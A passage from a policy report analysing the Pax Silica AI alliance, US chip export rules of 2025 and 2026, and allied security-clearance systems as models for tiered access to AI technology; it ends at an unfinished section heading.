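Pax Silica selects states mainly for what they can add to the AI supply chain. In Fortune (2025), a researcher at the National University of Singapore explained that Japan and South Korea make advanced semiconductors, Australia has critical minerals, and Israel has AI and defence technology. The United Kingdom was chosen for less tangible contributions in standards-setting and intelligence alignment. The researcher also thought a small founding group could coordinate more easily on sensitive issues.

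The *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes the text of the group's short founding declaration. The signatories encourage partnerships across the supply chain, from minerals to frontier models, and intend to strengthen their cooperation on economic and national security. They also "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration does not define a trusted partner, and it has no tiers, conditions for joining or procedure for removing members. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, observes that the declaration introduces no new semiconductor policies.

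Two Washington think tanks disagree on how many countries founded Pax Silica. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) gives eleven, while ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) gives seven. The State Department's account supports the lower figure. When Qatar signed on 12 January 2026, the department named six existing signatories besides the United States: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. MeriTalk accordingly reported Qatar as the eighth member. Higher counts may include governments that attended the first summit without signing. For example, the Netherlands and the UAE took part in the early discussions, and Fortune's researcher described them as an "outer ring" of contributors.

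Countries in the outer ring soon began to sign the Pax Silica declaration. The UAE had become the ninth signatory by late January, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), and the Asia Society (2026) dates India's signature to February. The Philippines joined in April. The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU at a summit in Washington on 25 June, according to its notice *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Reports differ again on how many parties joined that week. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counts nine, and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counts ten. The National named 21 members at the time, including the Netherlands. ITIF counted 25 by August, and The Standard reported 26 in November.

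Capability explains the choice of later entrants less well. The Philippines has minerals, electronics factories and a useful location. On the day the country joined, the State Department announced plans for a 16-square-kilometre economic security zone in Tarlac province, the initiative's first infrastructure project, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. Seven months later, President Marcos said there was no deal yet and his government had signed nothing. Daily Tribune's *Marcos stands firm on Pax Silica amid protests over Tarlac AI hub* (2026) reports that Indigenous groups, students and environmental campaigners opposed the project, partly because it could displace Aeta communities and farmers. The Philippines therefore became a member before settling the terms of its main contribution. The United States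 could have held back full membership until the two governments reached an agreement, which would have given both sides a reason to finish it.

Members get some practical benefits. At the June summit Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, announced Pax Pass, a scheme that would speed up partners' shipments of AI goods through Panama using advance approval and checks on cargo. But membership does not guarantee access to the most advanced models. The National reports that in the same month, the US Commerce Department forced the AI company Anthropic to disable its two latest models for all foreign nationals, including citizens of Pax Silica members.

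### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom, at what the State Department called the Pax Silica Founders Retreat. Besides sensitive technologies, the declaration covers critical infrastructure, such as the ports, energy systems and communications networks on which AI supply chains depend. The announcement that Tulsa Today reprints proposes five working groups on these subjects:

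- policies that favour innovation
- the adoption of AI in important sectors
- cooperation across the AI supply chain
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- the security and resilience of AI

The ten signers were the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India, so all of them had joined Pax Silica by February. The Philippines and the EU, which joined later, did not sign. Neither did the Netherlands, even though it is home to ASML. A list based on capability would surely have included the Dutch, so the date of joining seems a better explanation for who signed.

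Pax Silica now has something like three circles. Ten states have signed the San Francisco Declaration, about 26 parties have signed the founding declaration, and 35 countries have signed a separate statement supporting AI development and light regulation. These circles are lists of signatories, though, and nothing in the documents gives the ten access to technology that is withheld from the 26 or sets out how one of the 26 could join the ten.

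Members therefore have little to lose by also working with countries outside the group. Within days of signing, Australia agreed to hold talks with China on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of working with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing, according to The Standard. The declaration doesn't restrict such cooperation, so neither government broke a promise. Talks on safety may well be useful to everyone, but Pax Silica has no agreed way to distinguish harmless cooperation with China from cooperation that should lead to a member losing access.

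Its looseness has also helped it grow. A binding treaty with inspections would probably not have attracted 26 parties in eleven months, and some of those parties may accept stricter obligations once they have benefits to lose. The working group on security could draft minimum standards for data centres, for instance, and the group on supply chain hubs could offer faster shipping to members that meet them. American officials would have to give some assurances in return. The Asia Society reports that Helberg called digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should control its own digital systems, "backward and counterproductive" and urged countries to rely on partnerships with the United States. Britain's dispute over the F-35 suggests that even a very close ally will resist relying on the United States without guarantees.

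### Rules that a candidate can meet

The United States already uses a numerical test to choose members of its Visa Waiver Program, which lets citizens of member countries visit for up to 90 days without a visa. For a country to qualify, the refusal rate for its citizens' visitor visa applications must generally be below 3 percent, and the country must meet conditions on passports and information sharing. Poland's rate was above the limit for years, and it joined in November 2019 after the rate fell. The United States can also remove members, as it did with Argentina in 2002 and Uruguay in 2003, when economic crises made their citizens more likely to overstay.

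The US Visa Waiver Program works as an incentive because its target for visa refusals is public and governments badly want visa-free travel for their citizens. Its weakness is that American consular officers decide how many applications to refuse, so a candidate country can do everything asked of it and still fail. An AI alliance should base its tests on things that a candidate controls. To store another member's model weights, a state might have to make unauthorised re-export a punishable offence, answer inspection requests within a fixed number of days, and let testers from two other members try to break into the data centre.

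Demotion could work in a similar way. If a member missed a deadline or failed a test, the others would stop sending it new material until it passed. They would expel members only for deliberate breaches. A threat of suspension would be more believable than a threat of immediate expulsion, since the other members could carry it out without much harm to themselves. Suspension would do little about model weights that a member already holds, so the entry test for access to weights has to be the strictest.

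Deciding who should apply the tests is harder. If the United States decides alone, other members will suspect it of promoting its friends and punishing its commercial rivals. But Congress would be unlikely to let foreign governments release American technology by vote. A joint panel could instead certify whether a state meets the standard, while each supplier keeps the right to refuse a particular transfer. A supplier that refused a certified state would have to give its reasons. Repeated refusals would then be visible, and candidates could see whether promotion leads to access.

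Governments will accept the demands of membership only in return for something they want and cannot easily get elsewhere. In 2024 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems as part of an arrangement that brought it a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft and better prospects of obtaining American chips. It probably would not have agreed to this for a minor benefit such as a place on a working group.

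## Setting chip limits for each tier in export law

Access to American chips helped persuade G42 to give up its Chinese equipment, and an alliance could offer the same reward to states that accept its rules. Its officials would then have to decide how many chips a buyer in each tier may import and how the buyer must guard them. In the United States, BIS set such limits mainly by country in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Under the rule that replaced it in November 2026, BIS pays more attention to who will use the chips.

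### The three groups of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS started by requiring a licence for data centre chips sent anywhere in the world, then relaxed the requirement for some destinations. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulation, lists 18 favoured places besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.

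A buyer needed no licence if both its data centre and its headquarters were in one of these places. It only had to certify that it would not, without permission, pass the chips to outside companies or rent them to outsiders for training the closed models in category 4E091. A data centre in Germany did not qualify if its owner was headquartered in Poland, because Poland was not on the list.

The excluded group was China, Macau and the other places under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would normally refuse licences for buyers in these places, and for companies headquartered there that wanted to build elsewhere.

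Every other country had a limit. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) puts this middle group at about 120 countries, among them India, Israel, Singapore and the UAE. BIS would normally approve licences for each country until they added up to 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027, and would refuse them after that. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so the limit works out as follows:

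790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A government could get up to twice the standard limit by giving the United States assurances, although the regulation did not specify what these should contain. Because BIS limited total computing power rather than the number of chips, newer chips used up the limit faster. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a country could import only about 22,000 of them under the standard limit.

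The limit was generous for a single project. A country that put all 50,000 H100s in one place and ran them at 40 percent of peak speed could have reached 10^26 operations, the threshold for category 4E091, in about two months. In practice, several companies would have divided the chips.

BIS also let suppliers send small orders to the middle group without a licence. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year this way. BIS applied the allowance to the buyer's ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply it by setting up subsidiaries. Suppliers had to notify BIS before sending a shipment of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s).

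BIS counted only licensed chips towards a country's limit, so small orders did not use it up. Thirty unrelated companies could therefore have bought as many chips in one year as the country could license in three, and done the same the next year. Each company could also have used its 1,700 chips to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about ten weeks. BIS seems to have accepted these risks to spare universities and ordinary businesses the paperwork.

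### Approved companies

Larger buyers could apply to become validated end users, companies that BIS approves in advance so they do not need a licence for each shipment. National approval covered one company's data centres in one country. Universal approval let a company build in most of the world, but only companies headquartered in the United States or a favoured place could apply.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | Approximate H100s |
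|---|---|---|---|
| Small order | Any company outside the excluded group | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | All buyers in a middle-group country combined | 790 million for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences with government assurances | All buyers in a middle-group country combined | Up to 1.58 billion for 2025–2027 | 100,000 |
| National approval | One company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
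| Universal approval | A company from the United States or a favoured place | A share of the company's total computing power | Depends on the company |

Chips that went to approved companies did not count against the country's limit, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). By 2027, a single company with national approval could have held more than six times as many chips as all the host country's unapproved buyers together. The country limit therefore mainly put pressure on large buyers to seek approval and accept its conditions, and did not cap the total number of chips in a country.

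Companies with universal approval had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in the United States and the favoured places, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one other country. Those that were American also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

Suppose an American cloud company, Larkfield, owns 400,000 H100s and wants to put 50,000 of them in the UAE. The 7 percent limit allows only 28,000. Larkfield would have to own about 714,000 chips to put 50,000 there. It could instead put 28,000 chips each in the UAE, India and Malaysia. But the 75 percent requirement allows it only 100,000 chips outside the favoured places, so it could then put no more than 16,000 in Brazil.

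Larkfield would also have to scale back its plans for allied countries such as Japan and Germany. It has to keep 200,000 chips in the United States, so if it puts 100,000 in the middle group, it can put at most 100,000 in allied countries. A French company of the same size could keep all its chips in France. BIS argued that any export raises the risk of theft, but it did not require the French company to keep chips in the United States, so the 50 percent requirement looks more like industrial policy than a security measure.

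The percentages also favored large companies over small ones. A company with 20,000 H100s could put only 1,400 in any one middle-group country under universal approval, fewer than a local business could buy as a small order.

### What approved companies had to do

An approved company had to run its data centres to the FedRAMP High standard, which the US government uses for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either a 24-hour guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. The company also had to vet anyone with unescorted access, remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from its supply chain, and plan how to stop anyone from seizing its chips.

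Applicants for national approval had to explain how they would prove that the chips were still in the right country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers, because a chip in Shanghai cannot respond to a server in Kuala Lumpur as fast as a chip in Kuala Lumpur can. This check costs much less than an inspection and can run continuously.

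Some conditions covered model weights. If a connection was fast enough to carry a controlled model's weights out of the data centre within six months, the company had to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed interface. For a two-terabyte model, the rule applied to any connection faster than about 127 kilobytes a second, a speed below that of most home internet. Approved companies could run AI models for customers in the middle group, but they needed permission to train category 4E091 models there.

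BIS could withdraw a company's approval in one country or worldwide if the company broke the conditions. It could also do so if either government ended the arrangement between the United States and the host country, so a company that had followed every rule could lose its approval because of a diplomatic dispute.

### The objections, and why nobody can settle them

European governments objected to how BIS had split the EU. Ten of its 27 members were in the favoured group, while others, including Poland, Portugal and Austria, were in the middle group. European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The split also conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods move freely. A German company can normally send servers to its office in Warsaw as easily as to Munich, but under the AI Diffusion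 Rule it would have needed a licence or approved status for anything beyond a small order.

The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that exports carry some risk even when they go to an approved company in an allied country with strong controls. It also cited reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without restrictions. These are good reasons to control exports outside China, but they do not explain why Spain was in the favoured group and Portugal was not. The regulation listed the favoured places by name. Poland could have negotiated a higher limit, but there were no published criteria for joining the group.

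Companies worried about losing customers. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned in February 2025 that buyers in the middle group would doubt whether they could get enough American chips and would turn to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association told BIS that the US lead in chips strengthened the country's national security as well as its economy (SIA, 2025). If so, losing sales could also harm security, because revenue from sales helps pay for the next generation of chips.

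Few buyers could have switched to Chinese chips in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who headed BIS, told Congress that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would sell most or all of them in China. Even if Huawei had exported every one, they would have matched only four countries' limits in number, and each was less powerful than an H100. Smith's warning was more convincing for later years, because the limits ran to the end of 2027 and a company choosing a supplier for a new data centre has to consider where it will get replacements.

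Some also complained about how quickly BIS had acted. Comments were due on 15 May 2025, the same day companies had to start complying, so BIS could not have answered the comments before then. BIS did give companies 120 days to prepare, and it said that publishing three years of limits would make planning easier.

On 13 May, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would drop the rule. It adopted some of the critics' arguments, including that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS also promised a replacement, which took 18 months.

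An alliance can borrow the rule's methods, but their effects are untested because BIS dropped the rule before companies had to comply. Nobody knows whether middle-group buyers would have turned to Huawei, whether smugglers would have assembled large clusters from small orders, or whether companies would have improved their security to win approval.

### The rule of November 2026

The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. In its announcement, BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale sees the arrangement as a sign that parts of the government disagreed over whether to issue the rule. If so, an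 ally that negotiates its licence terms with BIS may not be dealing with the people who decide them.

The main new control is a remote-access threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, above which a data centre's suppliers need a licence. It covers companies from Macau and 24 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Venezuela and Iraq, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The threshold applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, including those run by American operators.

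BIS also counts some indirect use. Suppose a data centre in Frankfurt rents 600 H100s to a Chinese car maker and another 200 to a Dutch start-up that is training a model for the same car maker. The 800 chips total about 12.7 million TPP, so the supplier needs a licence. The start-up's chips count even though it is Dutch, because it is using them for a Chinese company.

Suppliers therefore have to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Large cloud companies already keep such records. Suppliers may stop selling to a small operator, even one with no Chinese customers, because checking costs more than the sale is worth.

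Data centres that were already over the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence. BIS exempts computing power that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop. But Katten warns that the rule's introduction appears to contradict this exemption, because it states that operators serving such systems will also need a licence after 90 days.

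BIS will judge licence applications under the remote access control case by case, but it still normally refuses licences to sell most advanced chips directly to Chinese companies. A softer policy on renting makes some sense, because a data centre operator can cut off a customer's access, while a seller cannot recover a chip that is already in China. The policy also gives Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced chips a reason to rent them.

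WilmerHale calls the 12 million TPP threshold notably low, noting that it is less than half the old allowance for small orders. But that allowance covered purchases by companies outside the excluded group, while the new threshold covers computing power for companies that could not have used the allowance. The threshold is better compared with what Chinese companies could rent before, which was a good deal more.

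BIS has published no limit on how many chips it will license for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The exempt buyers there have a US headquarters or parent company, and their suppliers must report each month what they sent, how much and to whom. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may also restrict imports if a country tolerates evasion.

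The UAE has separate terms. Holland & Knight explains that its buyers need a licence unless the transaction involves only companies that the United States has already approved. The United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to the UAE and other Gulf states in 2023, although the firm describes the requirement as new. So the exception for approved companies is probably the more important change.

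Another set of controls is meant to stop Chinese companies from having chips made through front companies. A chip factory must presume that an advanced chip is meant for data centres, and the new rule gives it fewer ways to show otherwise. If the chip is in the most tightly controlled category, the factory needs a licence to send it anywhere unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". BIS approves companies individually, while authorized status depends partly on where a company is headquartered. Packaging and testing companies face the same requirement.

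The rule formally repealed the country groups, the small-order exception and both kinds of data centre approval. BIS kept its worldwide control over chips made abroad with American technology and an older approval programme for other end users, according to National Law Review. BIS had created the first data centre approvals in October 2024, three months before the AI Diffusion Rule, so the repeal also removed a tool that did not depend on the country groups. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the details.

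### Sorting by country or by customer

The two American rules would treat some buyers very differently.

| Buyer | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Polish company with 5,000 H100s in Warsaw for European customers | Licence, normally approved within Poland's limit | No licence |
| Singaporean company with 1,000 H100s in Singapore for local customers | No licence, as a small order | Licence, decided case by case |
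| American company with 5,000 H100s in Malaysia for local customers | Licence or universal approval | No licence, but monthly reports |
| German company with 10,000 H100s in Frankfurt, 2,000 of them rented to a Chinese company | No licence, unless the Chinese company was training a very large closed model | Licence, decided case by case |

Sorting by country is easier to administer because a supplier can look up the destination on a list, and a government can see how much its companies may buy. It also helps where the main danger is a weak export office or a busy port, since every company in the country shares that problem. But it treats a harmless university the same as a careless trading company, and it may offend a whole country. It would also have missed the Chinese customer in the Frankfurt example, because Germany was in the favoured group.

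A rule based on the customer covers the Frankfurt case without restricting the Polish company. It would also apply to the German company if it took on the Chinese customer a year after delivery, when a rule based only on destination would no longer apply.

The difficulty is identifying the customer. An address is hard to fake for long, but a company can hide its owners behind several layers of shareholders or buy through a reseller. The government also relies on private companies to do most of the checking, and they make money when they find nothing wrong. Random audits would reduce this conflict of interest, but American inspectors may be unable to inspect data centres abroad.

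BIS regulated both by country and by customer in each rule. In 2025 it set limits by country but also considered where companies were headquartered and approved some of them individually. In 2026 it concentrated on customers but added licences for five countries. An alliance will probably need both methods. It could check customers in every member state, including the inner tier, and use a country's tier to decide how much extra scrutiny its ordinary buyers get. Approved companies could then import more without waiting for their country to move up a tier.

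The alliance should also publish numerical chip limits for each tier, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security did in 2025. Case-by-case decisions let officials respond to new information, but a Singaporean company planning a data centre cannot tell whether it will get 1,000 chips or 20,000. The alliance could review the limits each year to keep pace with new chips.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tried a limit that adjusts automatically, capping shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume that the supplier sells for use in the United States. This keeps domestic supply ahead of exports without constant revision. A similar cap would work poorly for allies, because their access would fall whenever American customers moved on to a newer chip.

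### Alliance members that still need licences

BIS dated its announcement of the new rule 15 November 2026, the day Singapore and the UAE signed the San Francisco Declaration. The new licence terms for both countries took effect four days later. Singapore had promised to help protect sensitive technologies, and the United States had named it among the countries with a high risk of diversion.

The formal US rules for exporting the H200 to Singapore are now close to those for China. BIS decides case by case whether to license the chip to a Singaporean buyer, and since January 2026 it has done the same for some Chinese buyers. China still faces tougher conditions, including the cap on volume, and Singaporean buyers will presumably get licences more easily. But a Singaporean official who has just signed a declaration with the United States could reasonably question what Singapore gained from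 it.

Israel also signed the declaration, but Holland & Knight points out that chip designers headquartered there cannot qualify as authorized, because Israel is not in the country groups that BIS uses for this purpose. They can still become approved, but those not approved by 19 November faced immediate disruption. Designers in Taiwan, which did not sign the declaration, can qualify as authorized. The Netherlands did not sign either, but its buyers do not need the new licences that buyers in Singapore need.

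The AI Diffusion Rule's groups would have matched the declaration's signatories no better. Of the nine states that signed with the United States, only Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom were in the rule's favoured group. India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE all had chip limits. Under the new rule, India has no limit and is not among the five countries that need licences.

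Political membership and export treatment should arguably be kept separate. Signing a declaration does not make a country's ports easier to police, and the San Francisco Declaration did not oblige Singapore to change its export laws. If every signatory automatically got unrestricted access to chips, smugglers would move to whichever one had the weakest controls. American officials would also have to exclude from Pax Silica any country they did not trust with chip imports, and the group would lose some of the partners it most wants.

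Keeping them completely apart has a drawback, however, because chips are the most valuable thing the United States can offer these governments in return for the help it is asking them to give in protecting AI technology. BIS could turn the factors it already weighs in each application, such as cooperation on enforcement, into published conditions, and promise to lift the licence requirement for any signatory that met them for a year. Singapore would then have a reason to change its laws, and the United States would not have to relax its controls until Singapore had done so.

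The exception for the UAE is a more modest start. It lets approved companies there trade with one another without a licence for each shipment, even though the United States still has doubts about the country as a whole. BIS could offer Singaporean companies the same terms while the United States and Singapore negotiate, provided it was satisfied with their ownership, staff and data-centre security.

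## Clearing companies, staff and sites

Governments that hire private firms for secret defence work check who owns each firm, who works there and how it guards its buildings. A firm that passes gets a facility clearance, the government's permission to handle classified information. An alliance could require the same clearance before a firm receives another member's model weights or training methods. But officials designed these checks mainly for documents and weapons work, and they are slow by the standards of AI research.

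### How an American company gets a clearance

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, oversees an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors. A company cannot apply to DCSA for a clearance itself. Under the federal rule, 32 CFR Part 117, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the company must need classified information for government work. The company must also have a record of honest dealing and be organized under US law and located on US territory, so a foreign firm can take part only through an American subsidiary. Companies may not use a clearance in advertising, according to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the government's online copy of these provisions.

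Sponsorship limits how many companies hold secrets. It also excludes start-ups that have excellent security but no government customer, and an AI alliance might want those firms.

DCSA next looks at ownership, and the company fills in a form about its foreign shareholders, debts, income and contracts. At a meeting in March 2026, an industry representative complained that one question, about any agreement with a foreign person, was so broad that answering it took months of internal work, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). An AI developer with business customers in a hundred countries would have many agreements to review.

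Three managers need personal clearances: the most senior executive, the facility security officer and the official who runs the insider-threat programme. The last two must be US citizens. Other senior people either get cleared or accept formal exclusion from classified matters.

The paperwork moves fairly quickly. A Department of Defense briefing gives the company until day 20 to upload its documents and DCSA until day 45 for its first review. Vetting people takes much longer. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports these average times for contractors' staff in 2026:

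| Clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

For both Secret and Top Secret clearances, officials spend longer deciding the case than investigating it. Older figures show shorter times partly because they left out the slowest tenth of cases. On that measure, *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, a federal progress report, gives 92 days for Secret and 205 for Top Secret across the whole government. GAO found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance grew between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. DCSA can grant a temporary clearance before it finishes a case, but only to US citizens.

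A cleared company still needs separate approval to store secrets on its own premises. The industry representatives at the March meeting said companies wait 12 to 18 months for a secure site to be accredited. DCSA then takes an average of 64 days to authorise a classified computer system.

### Inspection and reporting

Every cleared company inspects itself at least once a year, and a senior manager certifies the result in writing. DCSA also sends its own inspectors, sometimes without warning. Pentagon guidance generally calls for a visit every 12 or 18 months, but DCSA oversees more than 12,500 facilities and carried out only about 4,600 reviews in fiscal year 2025, an average of one visit per facility every 2.7 years. HSToday's *GAO* similarly reports that the agency completes less than 40 percent of its required inspections.

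That year, DCSA documented 815 company violations that could have exposed classified information, as well as more than 1,000 unfixed weaknesses. It had 329 industrial security employees in the field, or one for every 38 facilities. The counts don't show how many more problems it would have found with enough staff.

Between visits, DCSA relies on companies to report on themselves. They must disclose suspicious approaches to cleared employees, changes in ownership, and talks that could reasonably lead to foreign control. They must report suspected espionage to the FBI as well. These reports help the government see patterns that no single company could. In 2023, DCSA identified thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign attempts to obtain classified information or technology from industry.

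If a company fails to protect secrets, DCSA can revoke its clearance, and the company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. DCSA can also suspend the company from new classified contracts but let it finish existing ones if the customer agrees. Returning or destroying material works better for paper documents than for model weights, because a company that deletes a file cannot easily prove it kept no copy.

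### What foreign owners give up

Physical security and staff vetting give little protection if a foreign owner can order managers to hand over a file. The United States calls this danger foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). DCSA considers a company to be under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has used it, to direct the company's management in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. DCSA also considers whether a foreign government owns the investor, that country's record of spying on the United States, and how sensitive the information is.

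Foreign influence can come from lenders and customers as well as shareholders. A company must also report a foreign contract that brings in much of its revenue (Holland & Knight, 2024). For debts and contracts, DCSA may ask the company to change a loan, find other customers or separate the team that does classified work. The eCFR sets out a series of remedies that DCSA can use for foreign shareholders.

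| Remedy | Foreign owner's position | What the owner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Cannot appoint a director | Its shares and votes, but no access to secrets |
| Security control agreement | May appoint a director but does not control the company | Its seat, alongside at least one outside director who is a cleared US citizen |
| Special security agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | A minority of board seats and a direct voice in the business |
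| Proxy agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | The profits, and sometimes a veto over sales, mergers or bankruptcy, while cleared US citizens cast its votes |
| Voting trust | Effectively owns or controls the company | Much the same as under a proxy agreement, but trustees also take legal title to the shares |

A board resolution requires almost nothing of the foreign owner. The directors name the foreign shareholder, describe its shares and certify every year that it has no access to classified information. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British national who owns 10 percent of the voting stock and cannot appoint a director.

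Owners who control a company face a harder choice, between a special security agreement and a proxy agreement. Under a special security agreement they keep some say in the business, but outside directors must outnumber their own, according to a briefing from NDIA, a US defence industry association. The company may also have trouble getting the most sensitive work, which involves "proscribed information". This includes Top Secret material, nuclear weapons data and the most closely held intelligence. Before the company can see it, the government normally has to make a national interest determination, a formal finding that access would serve the United States. A proxy agreement removes that requirement, but other people run the company and the owner becomes little more than a beneficiary.

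The three agreements and the trust also require the board to set up a permanent security committee, and they may require the company to separate its networks and email servers from its parent's. The company and its parent generally cannot share an address. A foreign AI developer and its American subsidiary would struggle to train models together under such terms, because their researchers could not freely share code or a computing cluster.

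Owners from the closest allies get easier treatment. Since October 2020, a US subsidiary under a special security agreement has not needed a national interest determination if all its parent companies are in the "national technology and industrial base". This is a legal grouping of countries whose defence industries the United States treats as partly its own. Mondaq's *Defense Authorization Bill Repeals NID Requirement* lists Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, and Congress has since added New Zealand. Owners from these countries must still accept outside directors and minority representation.

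Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands are outside this grouping, although an AI alliance would need their companies more than New Zealand's. Congress could extend the exemption to the alliance's inner tier. It would be less likely to relax *Award of certain contracts to entities controlled by a foreign government*, a section of the U.S. Code that bars companies that a foreign government controls from Pentagon contracts requiring proscribed information, unless the defence secretary grants a waiver.

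### Foreign staff

Almost no foreign employee of an American company can see classified information. DCSA may make an exception for someone whose rare skills are urgently needed for a particular contract, if no suitable US citizen is readily available. The exception never covers Top Secret material, intelligence, or information supplied by a third government, and American officials must have approved any other information for release to the employee's own country. The company must use badges, escorts and separate work areas to keep its other foreign staff away from classified work.

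These rules fit badly with how AI laboratories hire. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had an undergraduate degree from China, slightly more than had one from the United States. Some have since become US citizens and could apply for a clearance, but many could not.

Citizenship is also only a rough guide to risk. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, an American airman with a Top Secret clearance, turned out to have posted classified documents in an online chat group. A year later, prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, with copying more than 500 confidential files about its AI computing systems. Excluding foreign staff would have stopped Ding but not Teixeira. Limiting each employee's access and watching for unusual copying might have stopped either man.

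A government can impose a nationality rule without a clearance system. The United States did so in June 2026, when its order on Anthropic's two latest models covered the company's foreign employees.

### The British and Australian systems

Britain also requires a sponsor. A company that will hold material marked Secret or above on its own premises needs a Facility Security Clearance, formerly known as List X status. The main difference from the American system is that Britain has no general rule that staff must be British, although some posts require it. Vetters normally look for five years' residence in the country for Secret work and ten for the highest level. A French researcher who has lived in London for six years might therefore qualify for work that she could do in California only under a rare exception.

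Australia's Defence Industry Security Program has four membership levels, the highest covering Top Secret work. It assesses a company's governance, staff, buildings and computer systems separately, which would suit an AI firm with excellent network security and an ordinary office. A company can apply before it wins a defence contract, at least at the entry level. Staff who need clearances must normally be Australian citizens. Australia shares the American shortage of inspections. Its national auditor found in 2021 that the defence department had poor arrangements for checking whether members followed the rules.

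### How allies recognise each other's clearances

Allies sign general security agreements, in which each promises to protect the other's secrets roughly as it protects its own. The United States and Britain have had one since 1961. If the British defence ministry wants to send a secret design to a company in Virginia, British officials ask the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) whether the company has the right level of clearance and can store the design, rather than inspecting the company themselves. DCSA answers in writing, and the two governments arrange the transfer.

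This recognition confirms only that a company is fit to receive something, and the supplier still decides whether to send it. A British engineer cannot enter a secure site in Virginia on the strength of a clearance alone, and a British company's clearance at home does not exempt its American subsidiary from needing a special security agreement.

NATO goes further by setting common minimum standards that national authorities apply. For example, an American company can give a Norwegian employee access to NATO information under a NATO contract if Norway certifies that the employee has the right clearance.

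Recognition can be unreliable even inside one government. Under the federal rule, American agencies are not supposed to repeat each other's checks on a company. But GAO reported in January 2024 that intelligence officials lacked reliable data on how often agencies accepted each other's decisions on individuals' clearances. An alliance of ten countries should expect at least as much trouble, and should publish how often members refuse each other's certificates.

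### An AI developer asks for top-tier access

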